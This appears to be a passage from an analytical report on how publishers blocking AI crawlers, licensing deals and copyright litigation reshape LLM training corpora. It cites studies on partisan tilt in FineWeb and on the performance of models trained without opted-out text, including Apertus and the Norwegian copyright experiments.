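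The AI company that runs the chatbot receives the question, the model's answer and often the user's complaint that the answer failed. A coding agent may also send back the result of running its code. If the company's terms and the user's settings allow training on chats, the company can learn from this private record, which partly replaces the public one. Competitors, universities and teams that build open corpora can't, and a company with more users has more to learn from. The effect is the same as if a platform had closed its data to everyone except one licensee, although no crawler rule or licence caused the shift.

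How much models lose is uncertain. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether they can learn about new software from documentation and code alone. Models have become far better at programming while new questions on Stack Overflow dwindled, so this progress evidently did not require a steady supply of them. Models might still be better at handling obscure faults that no manual mentions if the questions had kept coming.

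The company is now testing Stack Overflow for Agents, a service on which AI agents share solutions and check each other's work. If it succeeds, the site may again collect large numbers of problems and fixes, but agents will have written most of them.

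## News publishers: who blocks AI crawlers and who stays open

Thousands of news publishers decide separately whether to allow AI crawlers, whereas Reddit, X and Stack Overflow each have one owner who sets the rules for the whole site. Most publishers own the copyright in their articles, so they can sue over copying more easily than a platform can. Outlets that reviewers rate as politically neutral and factually reliable refuse AI crawlers far more often than partisan or unreliable outlets do.

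News publishers provide the clearest evidence that restrictions can change whose writing a corpus contains. But most of that evidence is about what publishers ask crawlers to do, and neither of the two main studies tested a model.

### How reviewers rate news outlets

Both studies use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website whose reviewers place each outlet on a political scale from "left" through "left-center", "least biased" and "right-center" to "right". They also grade its factual reporting from "very low" to "very high", looking at whether it cites sources and how often it has published false claims. Sites that regularly mislead readers get a warning label such as "questionable source" or "conspiracy-pseudoscience".

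Besides the million websites described earlier, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 rated outlets. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared two groups from opposite ends of the ratings. Its 3,369 reputable sites had high credibility, high or very high factual reporting, and either a political rating near the centre or the label "pro-science". Its 710 misinformation sites had low credibility, low or very low factual reporting, and a warning label. These criteria leave out accurate magazines with strong politics and popular outlets with a mixed record, so the gap between the two groups is probably wider than the gap between most pairs of outlets.

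### Who refuses, and since when

Of all the outlets that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked in 2025, 34.2% refused OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot. The rate varied greatly with both ratings:

| Rating | Outlets refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

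Outlets in every group were less likely to block ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT about it. Some publishers evidently want chatbots to cite their articles but don't want the articles used for training.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked the robots.txt files of reputable and misinformation sites for rules against any of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites were also more likely to have the file. If sites without one count as open, the figures fall to about 58% and 7%.

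Reputable sites banned an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while misinformation sites banned an average of fewer than one. Three regional newspapers in Arkansas and Tennessee, all with the same owner, had the longest lists, with 54 banned crawlers each. A single decision by a newspaper chain can close several towns' local news to AI crawlers.

To see how the bans spread, the researchers took old robots.txt files from the Internet Archive at six dates. The share of reputable sites that barred at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% by January 2024, then more slowly to nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites it went from 4.6% to 9.2%. The table compares bans on GPTBot with bans on CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler:

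| Date | Reputable sites barring GPTBot | Reputable sites barring CCBot | Misinformation sites barring CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 16.3% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 45.1% | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 52.8% | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 52.4% | 42.9% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 52.0% | 47.9% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 52.5% | 48.3% | 3.1% |

Bans on GPTBot stopped rising after May 2024, but bans on CCBot kept growing for at least another eight months. Publishers seem to have blocked the best-known AI company first and learned later that Common Crawl supplies data to many others. They also responded to news about individual companies. In July 2024, 26 reputable sites replaced a partial ban on Perplexity's crawler with a complete one, a month after the press reported that the crawler was ignoring robots.txt.

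Misinformation sites showed little sign of responding to these events. On four of the six dates, they most often blocked PetalBot, a crawler that belongs to the Chinese company Huawei.

### Server blocks narrow the gap

Reputable and misinformation sites look much more alike in how often their servers block crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues ran a test like Liu and colleagues' on each site's home page, using two crawler names associated with Anthropic. Servers blocked ClaudeBot on 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. For "anthropic-ai", which Anthropic says is not its crawler, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

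In May 2025, about 42% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites banned ClaudeBot in robots.txt. When the server blocks are counted as well, 42–67% of reputable sites and 26–29% of misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot, depending on how many sites used both methods. These ranges are rough because the percentages come from slightly different sets of sites, but they suggest that reputable sites were about one and a half to two and a half times as likely to refuse ClaudeBot, compared with fourteen times as likely on robots.txt alone.

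The owners of the misinformation sites may not have chosen these blocks. Of the 56 misinformation sites whose servers blocked both Anthropic names, only one also barred them in robots.txt, compared with nearly half of the reputable sites whose servers blocked both. A hosting or security company was probably filtering bots for many of the other 55. These data predate July 2025, when Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default, so the gap in actual access may have narrowed further since then.

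### Objections to the ratings

Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings depend on human judgement and mostly cover outlets in English. Its political scale is American, so a party newspaper considered moderate in Sweden might be rated left-wing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reduce this scale to three groups but don't explain where they put "left-center" and "right-center" outlets. These include many large newspapers, so where they are placed could change the results for all three groups.

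Random mistakes in the ratings, however, would make the gap look smaller than it is, because each group would contain some outlets that belong in the other. A false gap could only come from a consistent error, for example if reviewers gave better ratings to sites that looked professionally run, and those sites also had staff to maintain a robots.txt file.

A more serious problem is that the ratings don't show why an outlet refuses crawlers. Neutral outlets tend to be factually reliable, so the 58.0% and the 55.4% may describe largely the same newspapers. Those newspapers also tend to employ reporters and sell subscriptions, which gives them a business to protect. A site that exists to spread a message, by contrast, gains readers if chatbots repeat what it says. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not separate the effects of size or business model and left them for later work.

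The researchers considered popularity and concluded that it could not explain the gap alone. It may explain part of the gap. Fourteen of the misinformation sites they could reach were among the 10,000 most visited sites on the web, and four of those (29%) blocked at least one AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general, but fourteen sites are too few to be conclusive.

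A crawler that obeys robots.txt will collect fewer articles by reporters at neutral newspapers whatever the motive for blocking, even if subscriptions explain the whole pattern.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified websites by which party's voters share them, a measure that requires no judgement of quality. Other researchers had matched half a million Twitter accounts to US voter records and recorded which websites were shared by registered Democrats and Republicans. Scores ran from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to +1 for one that only Republicans shared, with 0 for a site that both shared equally. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti called a site balanced if it scored between −0.5 and +0.5, and hyperpartisan beyond that. At either cutoff, one party's voters share a site about three times as much as the other's.

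Among the 15,200 domains with audience scores, 18.5% of balanced ones refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of the hyperpartisan left and 7.0% of the hyperpartisan right. On both measures, outlets in the centre refuse more often than those at the edges, but only the reviewers' ratings show a difference between left and right. The predicted direction of any tilt therefore depends on the measure. Suppose neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets each supplied a third of a news corpus, and all text from outlets refusing GPTBot were removed. By the reviewers' ratings, the remaining text would be 19% neutral, 37% left-leaning and 44% right-leaning. By the audience scores, the left and right shares would remain almost equal.

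### Whether FineWeb became more partisan

Researchers can use FineWeb to check whether these refusals changed real training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that hyperpartisan domains' share of its tokens rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. These must be shares of the text from domains with an audience score, because 15,200 domains could hardly supply so much of a corpus that draws on millions.

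The share formula from the first section predicts a rise of about this size. Hyperpartisan domains start with 27.7% of the tokens and withhold about 7% of their text, while balanced domains start with the other 72.3% and withhold 18.5%. The new hyperpartisan share is

0.277 × 0.93 / (0.277 × 0.93 + 0.723 × 0.815) = 0.258 / 0.847

or about 30.4%. Blocking would then account for 2.7 of the 3.3 percentage points by which the share rose.

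The close match does not prove that blocking caused the rise. The refusal rates are percentages of domains, while FineWeb's shares are percentages of tokens, and large sites both hold more text and refuse crawlers more often. If the domains that refused crawlers held 30% of the balanced text and 10% of the hyperpartisan text, the formula would predict 33.0%, well above the actual figure.

The rates are also for GPTBot, while FineWeb contains only text that CCBot collected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report a similar pattern for CCBot but give no 2025 percentages by audience for it. They measured the refusals in August and September 2025, a few weeks after Common Crawl gathered the newest text in FineWeb, so some sites may have started blocking crawlers only after that text was collected.

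Between 2020 and 2025, sites also launched and shut down, Common Crawl changed which pages it visited, and partisan sites may have published more. In September 2022, 2.6% of balanced domains and 3.0% of skewed ones refused CCBot, so blocking can't explain any part of the increase before then. A year-by-year series would show whether the increase began in late 2023, when news sites started closing to crawlers, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compare only 2020 and 2025. They present the increase "without inferring causation".

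The paper's discussion section reports much larger changes since the period before 2023, with hyperpartisan left domains up 54.6%, hyperpartisan right domains up 43.5% and balanced domains down 11.3%. These figures can't describe the same comparison as the rise from 27.7% to 31.0%, which is an increase of only 12% and would reduce the balanced share by less than 5%. For the larger figures to be consistent with each other, hyperpartisan domains would have to start at roughly 17–21% of the text. The larger figures may come from different releases or a different corpus, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the smaller figures from the results section are safer to use.

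The paper's third set of figures uses the reviewers' ratings. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the figures for hyperpartisan content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left. If these were all shares of the same total, hyperpartisan outlets would have supplied over eighty times as much text in 2020 as all highly factual outlets combined. That is hard to believe, so the percentages probably have different denominators. The fall in reliable news still fits the high refusal rates at those outlets.

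"Hyperpartisan" is also a misleading name for some of the text that gained ground. To see how it differed from balanced text, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled five million sentences from each group and looked for pairs of words that appeared together unusually often. On the left, these included "climate" with "change", "union" with "workers", "grants" with "NIH" (the US medical research agency) and "student" with "Yale". On the right, they included "Fox" with "News", "pro" with "life" and "Jesus" with "God". The sources clearly include universities, unions and churches as well as political media. Their websites count as hyperpartisan because mostly one party's voters share them, even if a given page is about a research grant or a sermon.

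The left and right write about some groups of people very differently. In the left-wing sentences, "transgender" appeared unusually often with "people" and "rights", and in the right-wing ones with "children" and "school". "Immigrant" appeared with "detention" on the left and "illegal" on the right. A corpus with more left-wing and right-wing text and less balanced text would contain relatively more of these associations, but word counts can't show whether a model trained on it would repeat them.

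Educational quality did not fall along with the share of reliable news. As an earlier section reported, slightly more of FineWeb now passes the threshold for its educational subset than before 2022. The quality classifier scores text on whether it teaches something, so a clear page about photosynthesis scores well whoever publishes it. A developer who watched only this score would not notice that city newspapers were missing from the data.

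### Licences that admit one developer

Many of the publishers that refuse crawlers make exceptions for companies that pay. In 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde all admitted OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly refusing others. Each publisher had a licensing agreement with OpenAI. The largest agreement was with News Corp, which owns the first three papers, and was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

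A licensing deal can make an article available to OpenAI while it stays closed to Anthropic, Common Crawl and every university. If the Wall Street Journal and a blog both cover a city's vote on rent caps, OpenAI may train on both accounts, while a team that relies on open corpora may get only the blog. OpenAI's partners range from the conservative New York Post to the centre-left Le Monde, so the licences do not obviously favour one political side, but they do favour publishers large enough to interest an AI company. A small-town paper that blocks GPTBot has little chance of a similar offer, so its text is more likely to be missing from every developer's corpus.

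Publishers are also changing how they refuse crawlers. Until recently, most listed the ones they wanted to keep out. In June, Southern (2026) reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time now refuse AI bots by default and admit only approved crawlers. The Wall Street Journal has since started refusing bots by default too, according to Deck (2026) in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*.

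Under this approach, a new company or academic project has to ask permission before it can crawl. It also makes older counts less useful, because a study that searches robots.txt files for the names of AI crawlers could miss a file that bans all crawlers except a few.

### What publishers sell now

A licence puts articles into a pretraining corpus only if it covers training, and fewer new licences seem to. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, says in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that training is becoming less common in them. Most AI companies now want articles that a chatbot can look up while it answers. Tobitt (2026) likewise reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that the agreements commonly let AI companies use articles as reference points for users' questions.

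Several news publishers signed major agreements with AI companies in 2026. News Corp signed a deal worth up to $50 million a year that lets Meta use its content in AI products, about the same annual value as its earlier deal with OpenAI. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, agreed to supply content to Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant for a usage-based fee. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, shortly after announcing another with Google.

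Deals have continued through the autumn. Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and The New Yorker, signed a multi-year licence with Meta, according to Davies's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (2026). Apple has offered partnerships to more than 20 national, foreign and local news organisations so that Siri can use their journalism, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

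In November, Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). What publishers earn from it depends on how much of their content an AI product retrieves or displays and whether it credits them. An article used only to help check a fact may earn less than one that supplies more of the answer. This method of payment does not measure how much an article contributed to a model during training.

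The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025 for training as well as for use in products, for a reported $20–25 million a year. In June 2026, Google was seeking broader permissions from publishers, including the right to train its models, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026). The terms of most agreements are secret, so outsiders often can't tell which uses a publisher has licensed.

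If the trend continues, licences will do little to return reliable news to pretraining corpora, even at companies that pay for it. A chatbot could quote this morning's paper accurately even though its underlying model learned about politics mostly from older articles and from sites that never blocked crawlers.

Publishers are also trying to negotiate together. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that The New York Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist were among more than 40 new members of SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. Common terms could help smaller members, which have little bargaining power alone.

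### The New York Times v. OpenAI

How much a training licence is worth depends on whether developers need one. The most important test is The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which accuses them of copying millions of its articles to build their products. In April 2025 the courts combined it with about a dozen similar cases, including one by the Authors Guild, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan.

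The parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the main question without a trial, and he has not yet ruled. He approved 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). By late November the two sides had finished their written arguments in the authors' part of the litigation, but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing (The Authors Guild, 2026, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*).

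The main question is whether training is fair use. A judge decides this by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. The main disputes here are over purpose and market effect.

OpenAI argues that training has a new purpose because a model learns from articles instead of republishing them. Its expert found only 24 word-for-word outputs in a sample of 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles word for word, but it has no bearing on the complaint that people read a chatbot's summary instead of the newspaper.

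In their brief, summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers reply that models and newspapers serve the same purpose, delivering news to readers. They also point out that the companies copied whole articles, and that the companies' own experts admitted the models did not need news content to generalise. If the publishers describe that testimony correctly, it weakens the case for copying without permission. It also suggests that a model might keep its general abilities without news, though its knowledge of events and its political positions are separate matters.

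Internal OpenAI messages have strengthened the publishers' argument on market effect. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". His comments concern products that answer questions about the news, so they may count more against live answers than against training.

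The judge could rule differently on training and on retrieving pages for answers. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, argued that training the models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Such a ruling would strengthen the market for live access, which publishers already sell, but leave them little to sell for pretraining.

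Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government has sided with OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability. The government's statement does not bind the court, and the publishers asked Judge Stein to give it no weight, saying it ignored the evidence in the case and the views of the US Copyright Office, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026).

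The sums at stake help explain why some publishers settle and others fight. Rijo reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. If every work qualified, damages at the usual legal minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion, far more than any known licence. If OpenAI wins on fair use, the publishers will get nothing for the training itself.

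### Whether an open site has given permission

The case also raises the question of whether sites that never blocked AI crawlers have implicitly permitted copying. In their brief, the publishers deny giving the companies an implied licence, which is permission a court infers from an owner's conduct. They argue that copyright is not an "opt out" system, so an owner does not lose rights by failing to forbid copying. They add that they did object, through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

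If a court accepted an implied licence, a missing robots.txt rule could count as consent. Developers would then have the safest legal claim to text from the outlets least likely to have such a rule, which are disproportionately partisan or unreliable. EU law is already somewhat similar, since it lets commercial developers copy text they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the rights, in machine-readable form if the text is online.

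### Claims for smaller publishers

A ruling on 4 December 2026 may help outlets that can't bring a case like the Times's. Raw Story, a progressive news site, sued OpenAI in February 2024 under a law against removing copyright information such as titles and authors' names. A lower court dismissed the suit because it saw no concrete harm. According to Raw Story (2026), the federal appeals court in New York has revived the suit and told the lower court to let the publisher amend its complaint.

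Raw Story's claim is about text extraction, in which a developer's program strips menus, advertisements and layout from a web page and keeps the article. The program may also discard the byline and copyright notice. Raw Story argued that this involves unauthorised copying, a harm that courts have long recognised, and the appeals court agreed that the publisher plausibly had a right to sue. The judges did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

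This type of claim suits small publishers because they can bring it without first registering each article with the Copyright Office, which many online outlets never did. Damages start at $2,500 per violation. Nearly every web corpus is made by extracting text from web pages, so a win for Raw Story could also worry the universities and non-profits that publish open corpora. They would be less able than OpenAI to pay damages, and publishers could catch them more easily because anyone can search their data for an article.

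Around half a dozen publishers, including The New York Times, the Chicago Tribune and CNN, had also sued Perplexity over live answers by June 2026, according to Tobitt. Those cases will have less effect on what models learn in pretraining.

A broad win for the publishers in the OpenAI case would make old copies of their articles risky to use, including those still in Common Crawl's archive. Robots.txt can't do this because it only applies to new crawling. Developers would have the most reason to remove articles from outlets with registered copyrights and lawyers, which are mostly the established newspapers that already refuse crawlers. A win for OpenAI would make old copies safer to use, but publishers could still keep new articles behind server blocks and login walls. In either case, text from sites that want AI companies to have it would remain in the corpus.

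## What happened when models were trained without opted-out text

Opted-out text comes from sites whose robots.txt now refuses AI crawlers. If publishers win in court, developers may have to delete this text, even if they collected it years ago. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without it. Average scores on standard tests barely changed, but the models trained without the text did worse on some medical questions, on facts from tables and lists, and on claims written to mislead. These results are evidence about what models know, though the researchers did not test default values or stances on contested questions.

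### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between two models that are identical except for their training text. One learns from everything, and the other only from "compliant" text, whose sites do not refuse AI crawlers:

data compliance gap = score with opted-out text − score without it

A positive gap means that leaving the text out made the model worse. The gap depends on the test, the size of the model and the amount of training, so a gap near zero for one model does not guarantee the same for another.

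The full corpus was FineWeb-Edu. The researchers removed every document that robots.txt files, as of January 2025, closed to at least one of eleven AI crawlers or to all crawlers. This rule is strict because it removes sites that blocked only ByteDance's crawler as well as sites that blocked every crawler. The filter removed 8% of the corpus's tokens.

The researchers measured the gap in two ways. They trained separate models from scratch on the full and compliant corpora, which is the exact test but takes a lot of compute. They also took a model trained only on compliant text and trained it a little longer with some opted-out text added back. This gives an approximate result with less compute, because several tests can share one long training run.

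### Training from scratch

Each model trained from scratch had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and processed 100 billion tokens. Fan and colleagues then gave the models ten standard multiple-choice and sentence-completion tests. The table shows the published averages, the scores on four of the tests, and the average without the WinoGrande test.

| Test | All text | Without opted-out text | Also without 1,158 news publishers |
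|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average without WinoGrande | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

The compliant model's higher average comes entirely from WinoGrande, where it gained five points. This gain is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason that training on newspapers or science sites would make a model worse at resolving pronouns. The researchers trained only one model per corpus, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs on the same text. The safest reading is that any gap on these tests was too small for this experiment to detect.

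Some of the tests could hardly have detected a drop in performance, because even the model trained with the opted-out text did little better than guessing. CommonsenseQA, another of the ten, offers five answers to each question, so guessing would score 20. The two models scored 20.8 and 20.2.

Both models also trained on the same number of tokens, about 2% of what was available, so the compliant model read other pages in place of the missing ones. The experiment therefore tests whether the mix of text got worse, but not what happens when a developer who wants to use nearly everything has 8% less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models trained for long enough do better on a whole pool of web text than on a filtered selection, even when much of the pool is poor. That study concerned quality filters, not refusals, but it suggests that losing the opted-out text could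 hurt a large developer's model more than it hurt Fan and colleagues' model. Fan and colleagues also warn that larger models memorise more and might show a different gap.

### Tables, false claims and the news

The first clear gaps appeared on Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type. The compliant model did noticeably worse on facts that Wikipedia presents in tables, lists or databases, and on claims that people had altered to make a model answer wrongly. Fan and colleagues suggest that science and medical sites contain many tables, and that training on newspapers helps a model reject false claims, but they didn't test either explanation.

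They also tested what would happen if the remaining news sites refused crawlers. The compliant corpus already lacked the newspapers that do, so they removed whatever text remained from a list of 1,158 news publishers. This cut another 4% of the tokens. They report an average score of 42.6 for the resulting model, although the ten scores they list average nearly 42.8, and the change is negligible by either figure.

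More surprisingly, the model without news did no worse on Pinocchio's questions about facts that change over time or about political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The first result is weaker than it sounds because those questions come from edits to Wikipedia articles, so a model could learn many of the answers from Wikipedia or from pages that repeat it. The political questions test judgments about whether claims are true, not whether policies are good.

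### Adding text back late in training

In the second design, Fan and colleagues added back text from three groups of large sites that had refused crawlers: ten news sites, nine medical sites, and six science and mathematics sites. They did this at the end of a 100-billion-token training run and again at the end of a 1.7-trillion-token run.

Only the medical text made a consistent difference. In the longer training run, it raised the score on PubMedQA, a test about biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. PubMedQA's standard test has 500 questions, so the first gain is eight more correct answers. In the shorter run, the PubMedQA score fell from 57.4 to 57.0. The evidence that the medical text helps is therefore only suggestive, and the gain is small.

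The news text had no consistent effect, but the test was very weak. The ten news sites held about 1 billion tokens in a corpus of 4.5 trillion, and the researchers mixed them in in proportion to their share of the corpus. In 100 billion tokens of extra training, the model would have trained on only about 22 million tokens from those sites and ten times as much medical text. All three groups together made up about 3% of the text that opt-outs had removed.

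The choice of corpus helps explain why medicine stood out. FineWeb-Edu is more likely to include an explanation of diabetes from a health site than a news report on a council meeting. In a corpus with more news, losing the newspapers might have a larger effect.

### Copies on other sites

Fan and colleagues think the missing articles mattered little partly because other sites had republished them. To check, they looked for documents that shared a passage of about 50 words with three sites that refuse crawlers:

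| Matching site | Share of documents, all text | Share without opted-out text |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The share of documents matching the New York Times fell by a quarter after the Times's own pages were removed. Because the corpus without opted-out text is also smaller, the number of matching documents probably fell by about 30%. Many of the remaining matches were republished material. For example, one personal site had copied an article about a quantum computing laboratory run by Google and a NASA-linked corporation.

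The other two rows mean something different. Medical Xpress mostly republishes announcements from universities and news agencies, so when it blocks crawlers, a Stanford press release it carried can still enter the corpus from an Australian health site. Most of the Stack Exchange matches occur because an answer and another website quote the same source, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", rather than because the website copied a user's writing. Original answers to programming questions may therefore have disappeared much more completely than the 0.348% figure suggests.

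A match can also be a single quoted paragraph, so these figures probably overstate how much of the Times survived. People are more likely to copy a striking national story than a routine report on a city's rent rules. When a blogger quotes a newspaper's rent data, the data come with the blogger's opinion. Copies are therefore a better substitute for a newspaper's facts than for its way of presenting an argument.

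The compliant model did slightly worse than the model trained on everything when tested directly on knowledge from the Times. Another AI model wrote 1,000 four-option questions from Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant model answered 27.5%, while guessing would give 25%. But a compliant model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens scored 30.2%, so the additional text from other sources more than made up for the missing articles.

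The mix of writing changed only slightly. Fan and colleagues sorted both corpora by topic and format. The compliant one had a smaller share of news articles and of science and technology pages, and a larger share of personal blogs. Other categories stayed nearly the same. This is some evidence that refusals change the mix of communities in a corpus, since reporters and bloggers are different groups. But the categories are too broad to show a shift within the news, such as from neutral newspapers to partisan outlets.

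### Apertus: a large model that respects later refusals

A 1.5-billion-parameter model is a research tool, but two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre have built a much larger model, Apertus, also without opted-out text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The developers published both the models and the training data recipe.

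The team selected the million web domains that supplied the most text in English and the million that supplied the most in other languages. They fetched each site's robots.txt as of January 2025 and applied its refusals to everything collected from 2013 to 2024. For the sites they checked, this also excluded text collected before the site opted out, which usually stays in the data. If a site had no robots.txt available, they treated its text as usable.

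The rule cut the English dataset, FineWeb-Edu, by about 8%, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens. It cut FineWeb-2, which covers other languages, by about 4%, from 47 to 45 trillion. Most of the text lost from FineWeb-2 was in European languages with a lot of text online. The team does not give a figure for each language, so the losses in German or French can't be compared with those in, say, Romanian.

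The amount of text lost also depends on which refusals a developer respects. Of the English documents that the team counts as removed, 82% came from sites that refused GPTBot, 64% from sites that refused CCBot and 44% from sites that refused ClaudeBot.

The results show that the approach is workable, but they don't rule out drawbacks. The table compares base models. OLMo 2 is an earlier model related to Olmo 3. The training data for Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen is not public.

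| Base model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | Regional knowledge, 44 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 69.7 |

Apertus matched Llama on language understanding but trailed it by almost eight points on factual knowledge. The lack of opted-out text might explain part of the gap, but so might many other differences. About 40% of Apertus's training text was not in English, and its training method skipped 2% of tokens to keep it from reproducing documents word for word. The instruction-following version also lagged in mathematics and programming, which the team attributes to the lack of a kind of reinforcement learning used on most competing models. To isolate the effect of the opt-outs, the team would have needed to train a second Apertus with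 the opted-out text, but their report doesn't describe one.

Some people who use Apertus think its data rules hurt it. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages, said that giving up some data affects performance and general capabilities. An engineer at a Swiss company estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The article also lists limited computing power and investment as obstacles, and the users had no way to tell how much each factor mattered.

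The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), if a page's owner opts out in 2026, earlier crawls of that page are excluded too, and the rule now covers images and audio if the record includes the page's address. But the new models were made by training the old ones on 2–4 trillion more tokens, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page. A newspaper that first refused crawlers in mid-2025 can therefore keep its articles out of the new training text, but the new models started from ones that may already have learned from those articles.

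Apertus is also poorly suited to testing for an effect on opinions, because its developers shaped the opinions it expresses separately. For controversial topics, they wrote a charter of 11 principles drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building. Another AI model rated possible answers by how well they followed the charter, and the developers used the ratings in post-training. If the missing newspapers had pushed the base model towards one side on rent caps, this step could have hidden the shift. Outsiders can test the base models, which were released too and which the charter didn't influence, but they have no version trained with the opted-out text for comparison.

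Apertus, which was trained without opted-out text, still produced stereotypes. When reporters asked it to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, it described a 30-year-old man born in Zurich, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*. A few prompts like this can't show whether the stereotypes would have been stronger or weaker with the text included.

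### Norwegian newspapers and books

The strongest evidence that withholding text can affect models comes from Norway, where the government wanted to know whether it should compensate authors. The National Library has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published there. With rights-holders' consent, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without copyrighted books and newspapers (*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, 2024). Much of this material was never on the open web, so excluding it is different from excluding pages whose owners refuse crawlers through robots.txt.

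The base corpus had 40 billion words, and the extended one had 82 billion. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so training went through the base corpus about three times and the extended one about twice. The researchers then trained the base model further on separate parts of the copyrighted collection. They tested all the models on 28 Norwegian tasks, including translation, summarising and general knowledge. The table shows the average change from the base model.

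| Copyrighted text added | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| All, from the start | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books only | +3.22% |
| Fiction only | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain. The models in the last four rows had 10,000 more training steps than the base model, which may explain part of the difference. But extra training can't be the full explanation, because the model given fiction had the same extra steps and got worse overall. The comparison in the first row is also imperfect, because the researchers added more foreign-language text to the extended corpus to keep the balance between languages. As a result, roughly 16 billion of its additional words were not from the copyrighted collection.

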